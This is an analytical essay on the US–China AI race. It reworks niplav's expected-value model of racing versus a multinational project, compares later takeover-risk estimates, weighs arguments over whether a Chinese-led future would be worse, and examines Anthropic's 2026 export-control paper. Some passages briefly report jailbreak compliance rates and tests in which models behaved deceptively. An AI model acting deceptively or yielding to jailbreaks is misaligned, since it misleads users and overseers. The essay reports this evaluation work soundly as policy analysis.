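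The author partly admits this, noting that the simulated gaps are larger than a real lead would be, but expects only a slight effect. A reader suggested drawing the American date first and putting China a year behind, give or take about a year. The author made a similar change and reported that the values barely moved. With the reader's numbers, they should have moved a good deal. The United States would win about 84% of the time, and racing would score 0.821.

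Even 84% could be too low. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at about ten times China's, and growing. But the best Chinese models are only months behind, which suggests that computing power overstates the lead.

The overall level of risk is the other input that matters a great deal. The 10% in the model was meant to represent a typical reader's view, while a footnote gives the author's own estimate of catastrophe as about 55%. Going from 10% to 55% multiplies the odds by 11. Multiplying the odds of the other risks by 11 gives 73% for China after a race, 66% for China alone and 18% for the multinational project.

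| Assumptions | Racing | Ceding | Multinational project | Break-even chance of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published (US wins 53%) | 0.754 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 12–13% |
| US wins 84% | 0.821 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 38% |
| US always wins | 0.855 | 0.722 | 0.980 | 52% |
| Higher risks, US wins 53% | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.817 | 7% |
| Higher risks, US always wins | 0.428 | 0.289 | 0.817 | 26% |

Correcting the post's treatment of dates makes the case for racing much stronger. A supporter of the race who thinks the United States is nearly certain to win could accept the post's other inputs and still require a 50% chance of an agreement before giving up the race. Higher risks weaken the case for racing, because the multinational project keeps most of its value while every other option loses at least half.

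The author later gave one reader two more personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe: about 60% overall, mostly from worlds with a race, and about 45% without a race. If the 45% applies to China building alone, ceding is worth about 0.47, while even a guaranteed American victory at 60% risk is worth only 0.38. Racing would then be worse than ceding even without a treaty. The author may have meant the 45% to include more cooperative worlds, in which case the comparison favours ceding less strongly. Either way, the title's conclusion follows from a typical reader's assumptions about risk, not the author's.

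The result also depends on how much China would relax if it had no rival. The model lowers China's risk by only five percentage points, from 20% to 15%. If the risk fell to 11%, ceding would be as good as racing, given the published odds of winning. The author justified the small change on the grounds that the alignment problem is probably either easy or hard, regardless of effort. A reader replied that this assumes the conclusion, since the main complaint about races is that they reduce safety effort. The reader has a point, although the inputs let effort matter somewhat, since the multinational project lowers the risk to 2%. Another reader had drafted a similar model in which racing came out badly, and had to strain its inputs to reverse the result.

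### A slower America, and talks during a race

The model's largest omission is the possibility that the United States keeps its lead without accelerating. In the model, the United States always loses if it doesn't race, yet niplav ranks an American victory without a race above an American victory after one. When a reader argued that the United States might slow down and still win, or that China might slow down too, niplav accepted the point but did not know how to model it.

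As a rough estimate, suppose avoiding a rush cuts American risk by a quarter, as it does for China in the model, from 10% to 7.5%. An unhurried American victory is then worth about 0.879. An unhurried United States would have to win more than 20% of the time to do better than a racing one that won 53% of the time. That threshold rises to about 63% if the racing United States won 84% of the time, and to about 85% if it always won.

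Much larger reductions may be possible. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a worked example in which racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. American regulation alone cuts that to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. With those risks and the post's values, a certain American victory at full speed is worth 0.24 and a slower one 0.57. If falling behind meant a Chinese victory at full speed, worth 0.20, slowing down would still be better as long as the United States had more than about a 10% chance of staying ahead. The two sources were not designed to be combined, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

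In the model, the United States must also choose between racing and negotiating. Several readers objected that hardly anyone proposes to stop while China carries on, and that America could race until China signed. If the United States could return to the race after failed talks without having lost anything by the delay, any chance of agreement would justify trying. But the delay could reduce its chance of winning. If that chance fell from 100% to 84%, the break-even chance of agreement would be about 21%, still far below the 52% in the table. One reader argued that racing during talks would help, because China would have little reason to sign if it expected no competition. This may underrate how much an American race would damage trust, but it is a fair objection to how the post frames the choice.

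### War, power and the long run

The estimate also omits war, which mostly counts against racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list nuclear instability among the dangers that a race would increase. On the published numbers, racing would do no better than ceding if it added a 4% chance of a war that destroyed all the value of the future. If the United States were certain to win the race, the added chance would have to be about 15%. Few wars would destroy everything, so the real thresholds are higher. Ceding could also lead to war if a dominant China became more willing to use force, and so could a treaty that one side enforced with threats. One reader of the post recommended threatening China with conventional escalation if it refused to slow down.

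The model accounts for misuse of power by the winner only in the values it assigns to outcomes, and does so unevenly. The author gives a 35% chance that Americans in charge of the AI would ignore the public and take power for themselves, and offers this as a reason not to rate a Chinese-led future much lower than an American one. But the average American-led future is still valued at 0.95. If the 65% of American-led futures without a seizure of power were worth 1, those with one would have to be worth about 0.86, which is more than a Chinese-led future after a race. If they were worth less than about two-thirds, racing would score worse than even ceding, given the published odds. A multinational project could also fall into the wrong hands, and the model makes very little allowance for that.

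The model counts people in third countries only as part of the average and doesn't account for whether the winner shares anything with them. The difference in value between an American-led future and a multinational one is only 0.05, which has to cover everything an American monopoly might deny to the other 96% of humanity. This makes racing look better than it should, unless America shares widely. The small difference is easier to defend if most of the value lies in a very distant future, as niplav thinks, because a century of unequal access would then matter little. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today should use different inputs.

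Such a person should also care about delay, which favours racing. The post assumes that the multinational project would take about 20 years longer than a racing United States, and that an unhurried China would take about four years longer than a hurried one. The author says this matters but leaves it out of the scores. At a 20% chance of agreement, delay could reduce the value of the multinational future by about a tenth before racing became equally good. People now living could easily consider a billion deaths that faster medicine might have prevented a greater loss than that. The scores also omit another consideration that favours racing, which is that a third country or a private group could build the AI while the multinational project took its time.

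The last omission could change the estimate in either direction. The simulation draws values from bell curves, which make extreme outcomes rare. The author doubts this choice, and a character in the post's dialogue prefers a curve with a long upper tail. If one future in a hundred were worth a thousand times the others, the result would depend almost entirely on who was most likely to reach it. That could favour America if only open societies can discover what makes a future excellent, or count against any race if hurried winners tend to lock in their first ideas.

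The estimate also treats very bad futures unevenly. The chosen curves imply that a Chinese victory after a race would have about a 5.5% chance of producing a world worse than extinction, while an American victory would have less than a one in ten thousand chance. The American figure is hard to reconcile with a 35% chance of a seizure of power in Washington.

### Later estimates

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the danger of a race much higher than niplav did. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), the chance of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under strong international cooperation, with about ten years for safety work, to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of racing with agreement, modelling a leading country and another six months behind.

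| Source | Race or little safety effort | Leader slows down alone | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| niplav | 10% if the US wins, 20% if China does | Not modelled | 2% |
| Greenblatt | 75% | No comparable figure | 7% |
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 40% | No comparable figure |
| Roussel and colleagues | 15% | Not modelled separately | 0% |
| Gan | 80% | 29% | 27% after 12 months, 7% after 24, 2.3% after 36 |

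The high figures are less independent than they look. Gan reached 80% by adding the danger from the follower's programme to the AI Futures Project's 75%, and Greenblatt co-wrote that group's plan for an international pause. The zero from Roussel and colleagues is a simplification, because states in their model either race or pause with maximum safety.

In Gan's model, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the risk almost as much as a joint pause, to 29% rather than 27%. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because 81% of its initial progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. If the leader still finishes first, the values from the 2024 post make a full-speed race worth 0.19, a pause by the leader alone 0.67 and a joint pause 0.69. Pausing alone, which the 2024 post left out, therefore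 provides almost all the gain. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. The leader loses its lead if it stops alone for more than a year, while two years of joint restraint lower the risk to 7%.

Those figures assume that the danger ends for everyone once the first country completes its AI, perhaps because it can then protect the world from the other country's. If the follower also finishes its AI, the risk is 99% after a race, 94% after a year's pause by the leader and 79% after a two-year joint pause. Few assumptions in any of these models matter as much, and nobody has good evidence for this one. If the follower learned as much about safety as the leader does at full speed, the 94% would fall to 62%.

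How the leader slows down also matters. In Gan's model, a government that capped the monthly risk from its own laboratories would raise the global risk to 97%, because the cap would take effect late, when AI was already very capable, and let an unrestrained follower catch up. Spreading the delay over the whole period, with only 5% of computing power for improving AI and 25% for safety, would lower the global risk to 41%. If the follower is left out of the model, the cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65%. The AI Futures Project considers a cap on risk the best approach if a government could carry it out well, and thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when AI can help with safety research. But it accepts that slowing down earlier might be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models.

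Gan also estimates how long an agreement could hold. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a follower that secretly restarted could catch up faster, even though the visible gap stays the same. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start would need 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. Deterring a secret restart therefore takes more and more monitoring, until the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from the agreement. In the main example, this happens after almost 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. Requiring both countries to do equal safety research would extend the 19 months to about 25.

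An agreement that ended after 19 months would count as a failure in the 2024 model, where either the multinational project or China builds the AI. But in Gan's model, a year of joint restraint cuts the risk from 80% to 27% if both sides honour it and the first arrival ends the danger. So a useful agreement could be more likely than one that lasts until the AI is finished.

The chance of agreement also depends on the level of risk, but niplav varied the two separately. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the countries in Gan's model gain so little from restraint that an agreement is barely possible even at the start. At 75%, a renewed race would be so dangerous that a country might not restart its own programme if another cheated. The threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds until about month 10. The exact months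 depend on payoffs that Gan chose without evidence, but governments that believed the risk was 10% would probably be hard to bring into negotiations.

Most of the later models also count what states want, which makes winning look more valuable than it would to an impartialist. With the values in the 2024 post, a Chinese victory after a race is worth 84% as much as an American one, so humanity would lose 16% of the prize if China won. Roussel and colleagues plot cases in which a state that loses the race forfeits 70% or all of the prize, and they find that a smaller loss makes a joint pause easier to sustain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that winning is worth at most about 1.5 times what a state would have under an agreement, or 2 to 10 times if states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount they held.

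In Gan's example, each government values controlling the outcome four times as much as surviving without control. The two governments' payoffs add up to 5.0 if both pause, 3.8 if only one advances and 2.0 if both race. These totals leave out everyone else, but they point to a difficulty for anyone who wants an agreement for humanity's sake. The agreement depends on each side's threat to restart if the other cheats, and carrying out that threat would lower the total from 3.8 to 2.0.

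## Would a Chinese lead be worse for the world?

Aschenbrenner and Amodei assume that a Chinese lead would be much worse for humanity than an American one. niplav gave a number for the difference, but it was a guess. Four later essays, three of them by non-Americans, examine that assumption.

### A comfortable future that stops improving

Oscar Delaney works in AI governance and posts as OscarD. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) asks whether he prefers the United States to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) only because he has more American friends. He takes a fairly utilitarian view, so he values democracy and human rights only for their effects on welfare.

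On that view, OscarD thinks several common objections to the party matter less in the long run than they seem. Governments police speech because they fear losing power. If superintelligence made revolt impossible and everybody knew it, a secure government might tolerate protest and use tiny drones to stop anyone who turned violent. Superintelligent planners could also avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. He therefore expects people under the party to have fairly good lives on average. But he admits that entrenched dictatorships have rarely loosened their grip, and that free speech is worth less when it cannot change anything.

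His argument about minorities is harder to accept. He expects today's persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans to matter little in a future with trillions of people, most of them culturally Han Chinese. The arithmetic may be right, but minorities might be so small partly because the government had assimilated them by force. That would be evidence of how it might treat anyone else it found inconvenient, including foreigners.

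OscarD still prefers an American lead, mainly because he thinks it would be better for moral progress. Over recent centuries people have come to take the interests of peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, and he thinks most of these changes began in the West. If the best futures depend on moral ideas that few people hold today, a society that lets strange ideas compete is more likely to find those ideas, and the gap between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous. He blames China's illiberalism more on Communist Party rule than on Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

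The evidence for this is thin, as he partly concedes. He notes that Chinese people give 0.03% of national income to charity and Americans 1.44%, but he puts little weight on the comparison. When a reader asked for evidence that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, he called his claim "vibes-based". He is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values, but quite uncertain how much better.

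Another reader, Owen Cotton-Barratt, objected that a liberal society's advantages depend on many people having some power. If superintelligence puts a few people in charge, he argued, it matters much more whether those few want to become wiser, and the essay says little about that. Others asked whether the United States would still be a democracy by then. OscarD agreed that this danger was very real but replied that a country that might become autocratic is a better bet than one that already is.

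The blogger titotal objected that the essay treats the party's present values as fixed, although the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the past century. OscarD replied that rulers could use superintelligence to lock in their values. If OscarD is right, Chinese rule might never end, and the loss would be far larger than from the temporary bad period that titotal's objection allows for.

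### Whether the ruler would matter

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people worry too much about who would rule after a technological singularity, in which AI compresses millennia of progress into a few years. He thinks Xi Jinping sent Uyghurs to camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with the power such AI would give. He also expects there to be so much wealth that how it was divided would hardly matter. He concludes that the difference between Chinese, American and corporate control is too small to justify reducing humanity's chance of survival.

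Alexander admits that this works only if the ruler is "not actively a sadist", a standard he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet. But a ruler could do great harm without being a sadist. Some would sacrifice a great deal of other people's freedom for slightly more security, and others might sincerely believe that their enemies deserve to suffer. OscarD also disagrees with Alexander, and thinks these rulers differ in how likely they are to encourage moral reflection.

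Alexander later sounded less relaxed, writing on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025 that the more important someone thinks AI will be, the more it should matter to them that the free world gets it first. But he also argued there that safety rules would barely affect America's position, which would mean the United States has little need to trade safety for a lead. This makes the two essays easier to reconcile than they look.

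### A survey about hell

Wei Dai, another reader of OscarD's essay, raised a danger OscarD had not considered. He argued that although the West has more utilitarians, it also has far more people who believe that some behaviour, or even some thoughts, deserves eternal punishment, and that these people could use superintelligence to build a hell. Wei Dai was torn but leaned slightly towards a CCP-led future, despite his family's history with the party, and thought both futures incredibly risky.

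David Althaus replied with a survey he and his colleagues ran for *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They asked adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia whether they agreed that, if hell did not exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two other statements described a system that would make deserving people feel unbearable pain forever. The researchers counted only people who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" when asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer, and said at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

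On this measure, about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American ones endorsed eternal punishment, depending on the statement. If those figures are right, they weaken Wei Dai's argument. They also suggest that a country's religion is a poor guide to how many of its people hold this view. Most people in China are atheists or agnostics, while mostly Muslim Pakistan had rates close to those of the United States and the United Kingdom.

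The data have serious problems, however. The researchers surveyed 3,082 people but kept only 1,084, excluding those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave impossible birth years or badly contradicted themselves. Wei Dai had noticed that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese respondents appeared to say that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. After filtering, the 58% fell to 10%. Wei Dai took the drop as a sign that Chinese participants had answered less carefully and that even their filtered data might be less reliable.

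Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, replied that people clicking at random would rarely meet the definition, and that the results held up even with nobody excluded. Someone answering at random would indeed have only about a 4% chance of meeting it, given a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing about hell, a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever" and a very high chance of choosing at least 1%. Random answers would therefore have pulled the Chinese figure down. But "Forever" was the last option on its list, and someone who tended to agree with statements and choose the most extreme answer could easily meet the definition. Differences in translation could also have affected the results.

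The sample also averages only about 180 people per country, so a gap of five percentage points between countries could easily arise by chance. Online samples may not represent their countries either, and few people who endorse hell in a survey would actually create one. The survey is a reason to worry about extreme punishment under any ruler, but it is much weaker evidence about whether China or the United States is the greater danger, especially since the people in control might think quite differently from the public.

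### What a citizen of neither country could expect

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted by Tomás B. in 2025, asks the question most directly. (USG stands for the US government.) Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, doubts that AGI would serve a great power's national interest. The post asks why, if it did, someone from a third country should cheer for either side.

One argument for indifference about which country leads is that American leaders tend to think their values suit everybody, while China's government mostly claims that its system suits China. One commenter therefore thought an American AI would be more likely to impose a single order on the world, and a Chinese one more likely to leave other countries alone. The best reply is that people who believe in universal rights also have a reason to care about foreigners. Leaving other countries alone could also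 mean not sharing new medicines with them.

Some commenters hoped a communist party would share the wealth from AI more fairly than American billionaires would. Others answered that Xi has criticised generous welfare benefits as "welfarism", and that American voters would have several chances to change course as machines took their jobs. OscarD, replying to the same argument in the comments on his own essay, worried that the party might neglect people once it no longer needed their labour and they could not vote to protect themselves. These arguments are about sharing within China or within the United States, and nobody in either discussion offered much evidence about which country would share more with the rest of the world.

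Claims about national values do little to answer this question. One commenter cited the political scientist Christian Welzel, who analysed survey data from 87 countries. He found more support for personal freedom, gender equality and democracy in Japan than in the United States or the United Kingdom, and the gap between Asia and the West disappeared once he accounted for education and access to information. This supports OscarD's view that the concern should be Communist Party rule, since the Chinese public might choose very different policies if it could.

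The better arguments for an American lead are about institutions. Courts, elections, a free press and independent organisations could help stop someone from using early AGI to seize power, and the world would be more likely to hear about accidents and reckless decisions. These protections would help foreigners too, but only for as long as they lasted. One reader guessed that an American-led future would have a wider range of possible outcomes, from very good to very bad, while another guessed that a Chinese-led future would.

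### Three different fears

People who say that America must win often have different disasters in mind. Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, quotes Amodei, Aschenbrenner, OpenAI's Sam Altman and others, and finds that the rhetoric slides between three fears:

- **Conquest.** China overthrows the American government, perhaps while taking over the world.
- **Imitation.** China becomes richer and more admired, and other countries copy its way of governing.
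- **Entrenchment.** The party uses AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, whereas an American victory would have allowed the United States to replace it.

Panickssery considers the fear of conquest unfounded, because China has shown little interest in ruling distant countries or converting them to its ideology. He also gives the best counterargument, that a European in 1895 could have said much the same about the United States, which then had a tiny army but soon became a world power. One reader added that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world with almost no effort or risk, it obviously would. That seems too confident, but weakness may explain much of China's past restraint.

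For an impartialist, it matters whether the realistic fear is Chinese conquest or other countries imitating China, because the two would harm different groups of people. Conquest could harm almost everyone. Imitation would mostly harm people whose governments became more repressive, and China could make this worse by selling cheap surveillance systems to friendly dictators. But countries could also reject the Chinese model, or drop it later, so the harm need not be permanent.

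Entrenchment would mostly harm people in China, and an American lead would prevent it only if the United States then intervened. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would rule that out, so his plan does not address this fear.

One reader described a fourth fear, that the party might permanently control part of space and suppress moral progress there. This is close to OscarD's concern, and it could happen without the party conquering anyone. But if several powers divided space, only the party's share would suffer, so the loss would be smaller than if it ruled everything.

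### Who would be more careful

Even if the two futures were equally good, a Chinese lead could be worse because a Chinese project might be more likely to lose control of its AI. OscarD thinks far fewer people in China understand the danger from misaligned superintelligence. He also points out that China is behind, so any lead it took would probably be narrow, with both countries rushing. Commenters on Tomás B.'s post could not name Chinese equivalents of the independent groups that test Western models, or Chinese researchers who had resigned in protest over safety. One did find Chinese discussion of AI safety, some of it about human extinction, but it was less prominent than the American discussion.

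A June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong argues that the party could be the more careful of the two. A party obsessed with staying in power has every reason to fear an AI that nobody controls, the essay argues, so people who are more cynical about its motives might have more reason to trust it to stop such a system. The essay concludes that China will not win the race, but that it would not be much worse if it did.

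The author also finds signs that Beijing puts other goals ahead of speed. China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and its government publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. In 2025 private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. A reader of OscarD's essay added that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had met a member of China's Politburo who seemed to take the risk of an AI takeover very seriously.

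The best reply to the essay is that the party might expect AI to serve it more loyally than people do. If AI could watch citizens and officials better than people can, the party's fear of losing power would be a reason to adopt it quickly. The author also worries that local officials might hide bad news, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl, and that a Chinese whistleblower could safely report a problem only to superiors. China may also have refused the chips simply to build up its own chip industry. Beijing does not seem to be putting AGI above everything else, but that is weak evidence of how careful it would be if it came close to winning.

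Tests of individual models also don't show whether a Chinese lead would be worse for the world. In Cisco's tests, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek failed to block any harmful requests, but Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96% of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%. In another comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 behaved deceptively in 14.5% of cases, while two small OpenAI models did so in 47% and 59%. The American models in both comparisons are far behind today's most advanced models, and none of these results measures how a government would behave in a crisis.

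### How much risk the difference could justify

One reader of OscarD's essay suggested that China's government could be worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, and that the tensions created by trying to beat it could still do more harm than its victory. OscarD partly agreed, replying that democratising China might be desirable but not worth the geopolitical harm.

How much danger an impartialist should accept can be worked out roughly. Let *v* be the value of a Chinese-led future as a fraction of an American-led one, *q* the chance that America leads, and *r* the chance of catastrophe. If racing changes these chances to *q′* and *r′*, it is worthwhile when

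(1 − r′)(q′ + (1 − q′)v) > (1 − r)(q + (1 − q)v)

In the invented example below, the risk of catastrophe is 10% if America does not race. The last two columns give the highest total risk at which racing would still be worthwhile. For simplicity, the risk is the same whoever leads.

| Value of a Chinese-led future, if an American-led one is worth 100 | Racing raises the chance of an American lead from 60% to 90% | Racing raises it from 90% to 95% |
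|---|---|---|
| 95 | 11.4% | 10.2% |
| 80 | 15.5% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 24.2% | 12.3% |
| 10 | 36.7% | 14.2% |
| −50 (worse than extinction) | 57.6% | 17.3% |

Almost any added danger makes racing a mistake if a Chinese-led future would be only slightly worse than an American-led one. If it would be terrible, quite a large risk can be worth taking, but only if racing greatly improves America's chances. Suppose racing doubles the risk from 10% to 20%. In the middle column, racing is worthwhile if a Chinese-led future would be worth less than about 64. In the last column, the threshold is −100, which is as bad as an American-led future would be good. The last column may be closer to the present situation because American companies are already ahead, though nobody knows how secure their lead is.

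The value of a future also depends on how long the difference in welfare lasts. If Chinese rule halved people's welfare for the first tenth of humanity's future and then ended, the total loss would be 5%, as in the first row of the table. If it halved welfare forever, the loss would be 50%, as in the third row. The disagreement between titotal and OscarD could therefore change the acceptable risk in the middle column from about 11% to 24%.

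A permanent difference also requires American democracy to last. If it had a 1% chance of permanent collapse each decade, it would be more likely than not to collapse within 700 years.

The same reasoning applies to differences in safety. One commenter on Tomás B.'s post complained that people ask which country's AGI would be safer but rarely ask how much safer, and gave the example of a 15% chance of catastrophe if America leads and 22% if China does. If a future without catastrophe would be equally good whichever country led, a race that raised America's chance of leading from 60% to 90% would reduce the overall risk only if it kept the risk from an American lead below about 17%.

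Another commenter doubted that the choice is often between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. They thought the choice was more often between China getting AGI 3 to 6 months after the United States and getting it 6 to 12 months after. If so, a policy that slows China down would add only a few months to the American safety margin.

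## Anthropic's 2026 argument for a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from 14 May, estimates that the United States could lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months, provided that Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese laboratories from copying American models. The reasoning goes back to an essay Amodei wrote in January 2025, after a Chinese company surprised investors.

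### The DeepSeek essay

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's AI progress, because its engineers learned to do more with fewer chips.

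Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a model of a given quality about fourfold each year. DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older, so its low costs were about what the trend predicted. He argued that cheaper training would not reduce the demand for chips, because companies put the savings into better models. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips.

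American companies would have those chips. Amodei predicted that if China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't get them, he expected the United States and its allies to lead alone for a while, and thought they might make the lead last by using their AI to build better AI. He doubted that smuggling could close the gap. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 advanced chips, worth about $1 billion, and he thought smugglers could hide that much trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth.

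Amodei made the link to safety soon afterwards in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. A country can get ahead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down, and he preferred slowing the rival where possible because it leaves more time for caution. Like Aschenbrenner, he suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months of its lead on safety. He thought two years was the largest gap anyone could achieve, and admitted that the plan might be futile.

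### How a chip gap becomes a lead

In the 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data to compete but too few chips, and that they keep up through two workarounds. One is to use American chips, either by smuggling them or by renting time in data centres in Southeast Asia. When the paper came out, US export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The other workaround is distillation, or training a model on a rival model's outputs. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those outputs.

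If Washington closed both routes, the shortage of chips would have its full effect. That effect would also grow over time, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and use stronger models to help develop their successors.

Anthropic reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match McGuire's estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* under his most generous assumptions about Huawei. His middle estimates are under 3% and 1%. The research group Epoch AI later reached a similar figure for 2026 by a different method. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million, but Huawei's chips are so much weaker that their combined computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, which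 feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

So Anthropic did not exaggerate Huawei's weakness. But Huawei's output is only part of China's supply, which also includes imported, smuggled and rented chips. For the whole sector, Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much computing power as China. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated what America's advantage in chips made in 2026 would be under other policies.

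Amodei's guess about falling costs gives a rough way to turn these ratios into months. If better methods cut the computing needed to train a given model to a quarter each year, and both sides learn them, a country with a quarter of the leader's chips can train today's best model a year from now, and a country with a sixteenth can do it in two years.

| Policy | American advantage in computing power | Implied lead |
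|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | 1.2 to 6.7 times | 2 to 16 months |
| Tighter controls, in the estimate Anthropic cites | 11 times | 21 months |
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 to 49 times | 26 to 34 months |

By this calculation, a lead of 12 to 24 months is plausible. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) already put the American advantage at about ten times, which should have produced a lead of 20 months, and the actual lead is much shorter. In July 2026 Lawfare reported a joint American and British evaluation in which China's Kimi K3 roughly equalled the leading American models of six months earlier.

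Anthropic would attribute the missing 14 months to distillation and to smuggled or rented chips. But some of the gap may exist because ideas also spread through published research and through people who change jobs, and because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers. The more these other causes matter, the less Washington would gain by blocking the two workarounds.

China might also steal a finished model. A LessWrong reader in the thread *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* thought it would do so almost immediately, but might lack the chips to run many copies. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping a state's spies out for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the government and the models themselves.

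### Who gains in the two scenarios

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has acted and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it has not acted and China is only a few months behind.

| Who | Long American lead | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its allies | They set the rules for AI, grow faster, secure their networks and attract more partners | They have no security advantage over China in AI |
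| China's government and companies | They sell AI only to a narrow group of autocracies, and Beijing comes under pressure to cooperate | They gain military power, customers and influence abroad |
| People in China | Their government has weaker tools of repression | They face automated repression on a large scale |
| Lower-income countries | They use American AI and share in the resulting growth | They get cheaper Chinese models that work well enough, along with more Chinese influence and hacking |

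The last row is the hardest to accept from an impartial standpoint. Anthropic lists cheap, effective AI in the Global South among the bad features of its second scenario, because the data centres belong to Huawei and Alibaba. Its third policy request is to promote American AI exports and lock in American infrastructure now, so that Chinese companies can't gain the footholds they would need to compete on cost later. A hospital in Dhaka would normally gain from two suppliers competing on price. The paper gives no prices for the first scenario and promises no access to countries that can't pay.

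Anthropic gives reasons to think foreigners would be better off with American systems. Chinese surveillance technology has already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and in the second scenario Chinese hackers get into critical infrastructure in most countries. Those are real harms, but they justify better security and restrictions on surveillance tools much more clearly than they justify keeping cheap models for clinics and schools off the market.

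Anthropic's offer to people in China has become less generous since 2025. Amodei wrote in a footnote to the DeepSeek essay that everyone should benefit from AI and that the goal was only to deny authoritarian states military dominance. He told ChinaTalk that American companies could rent their models to Chinese users for work on cancer drugs or energy while blocking military requests, and that in the long run all uses of AI should reach everyone. The 2028 paper says it does not seek to undermine the Chinese people, but it contains no such offer and recommends that Washington restrict access to models. A practical reason for the change is that a laboratory can distil any model it can query, so renting models to Chinese users also lets competitors copy them. A company could still give access to vetted hospitals and research institutes, though it would lose some secrecy.

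### Whether the safety evidence fits the argument

Anthropic says that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner and with less testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. In support, it cites evidence that only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites tests in which DeepSeek's R1-0528, when given a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

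The second comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls. The department's role doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the Chinese model tested was about a year old when Anthropic cited it. More recent evidence partly supports Anthropic. An outside assessment in April 2026 found that Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse dangerous requests of this kind far more often than leading American models did.

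The count of 3 out of 13 measures publication, and some testing in China isn't public. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT's tests have found high risks, but most of the reported results don't name the model. Such results may help a regulator, but foreigners can't use them to tell which models to avoid.

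AI safety practice in China also changed during 2026. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, covers a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks. A new standards group met in March under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he wants countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results.

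The most useful comparison across countries is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies using evidence up to June.

| Company | Country | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and UK | C | D |
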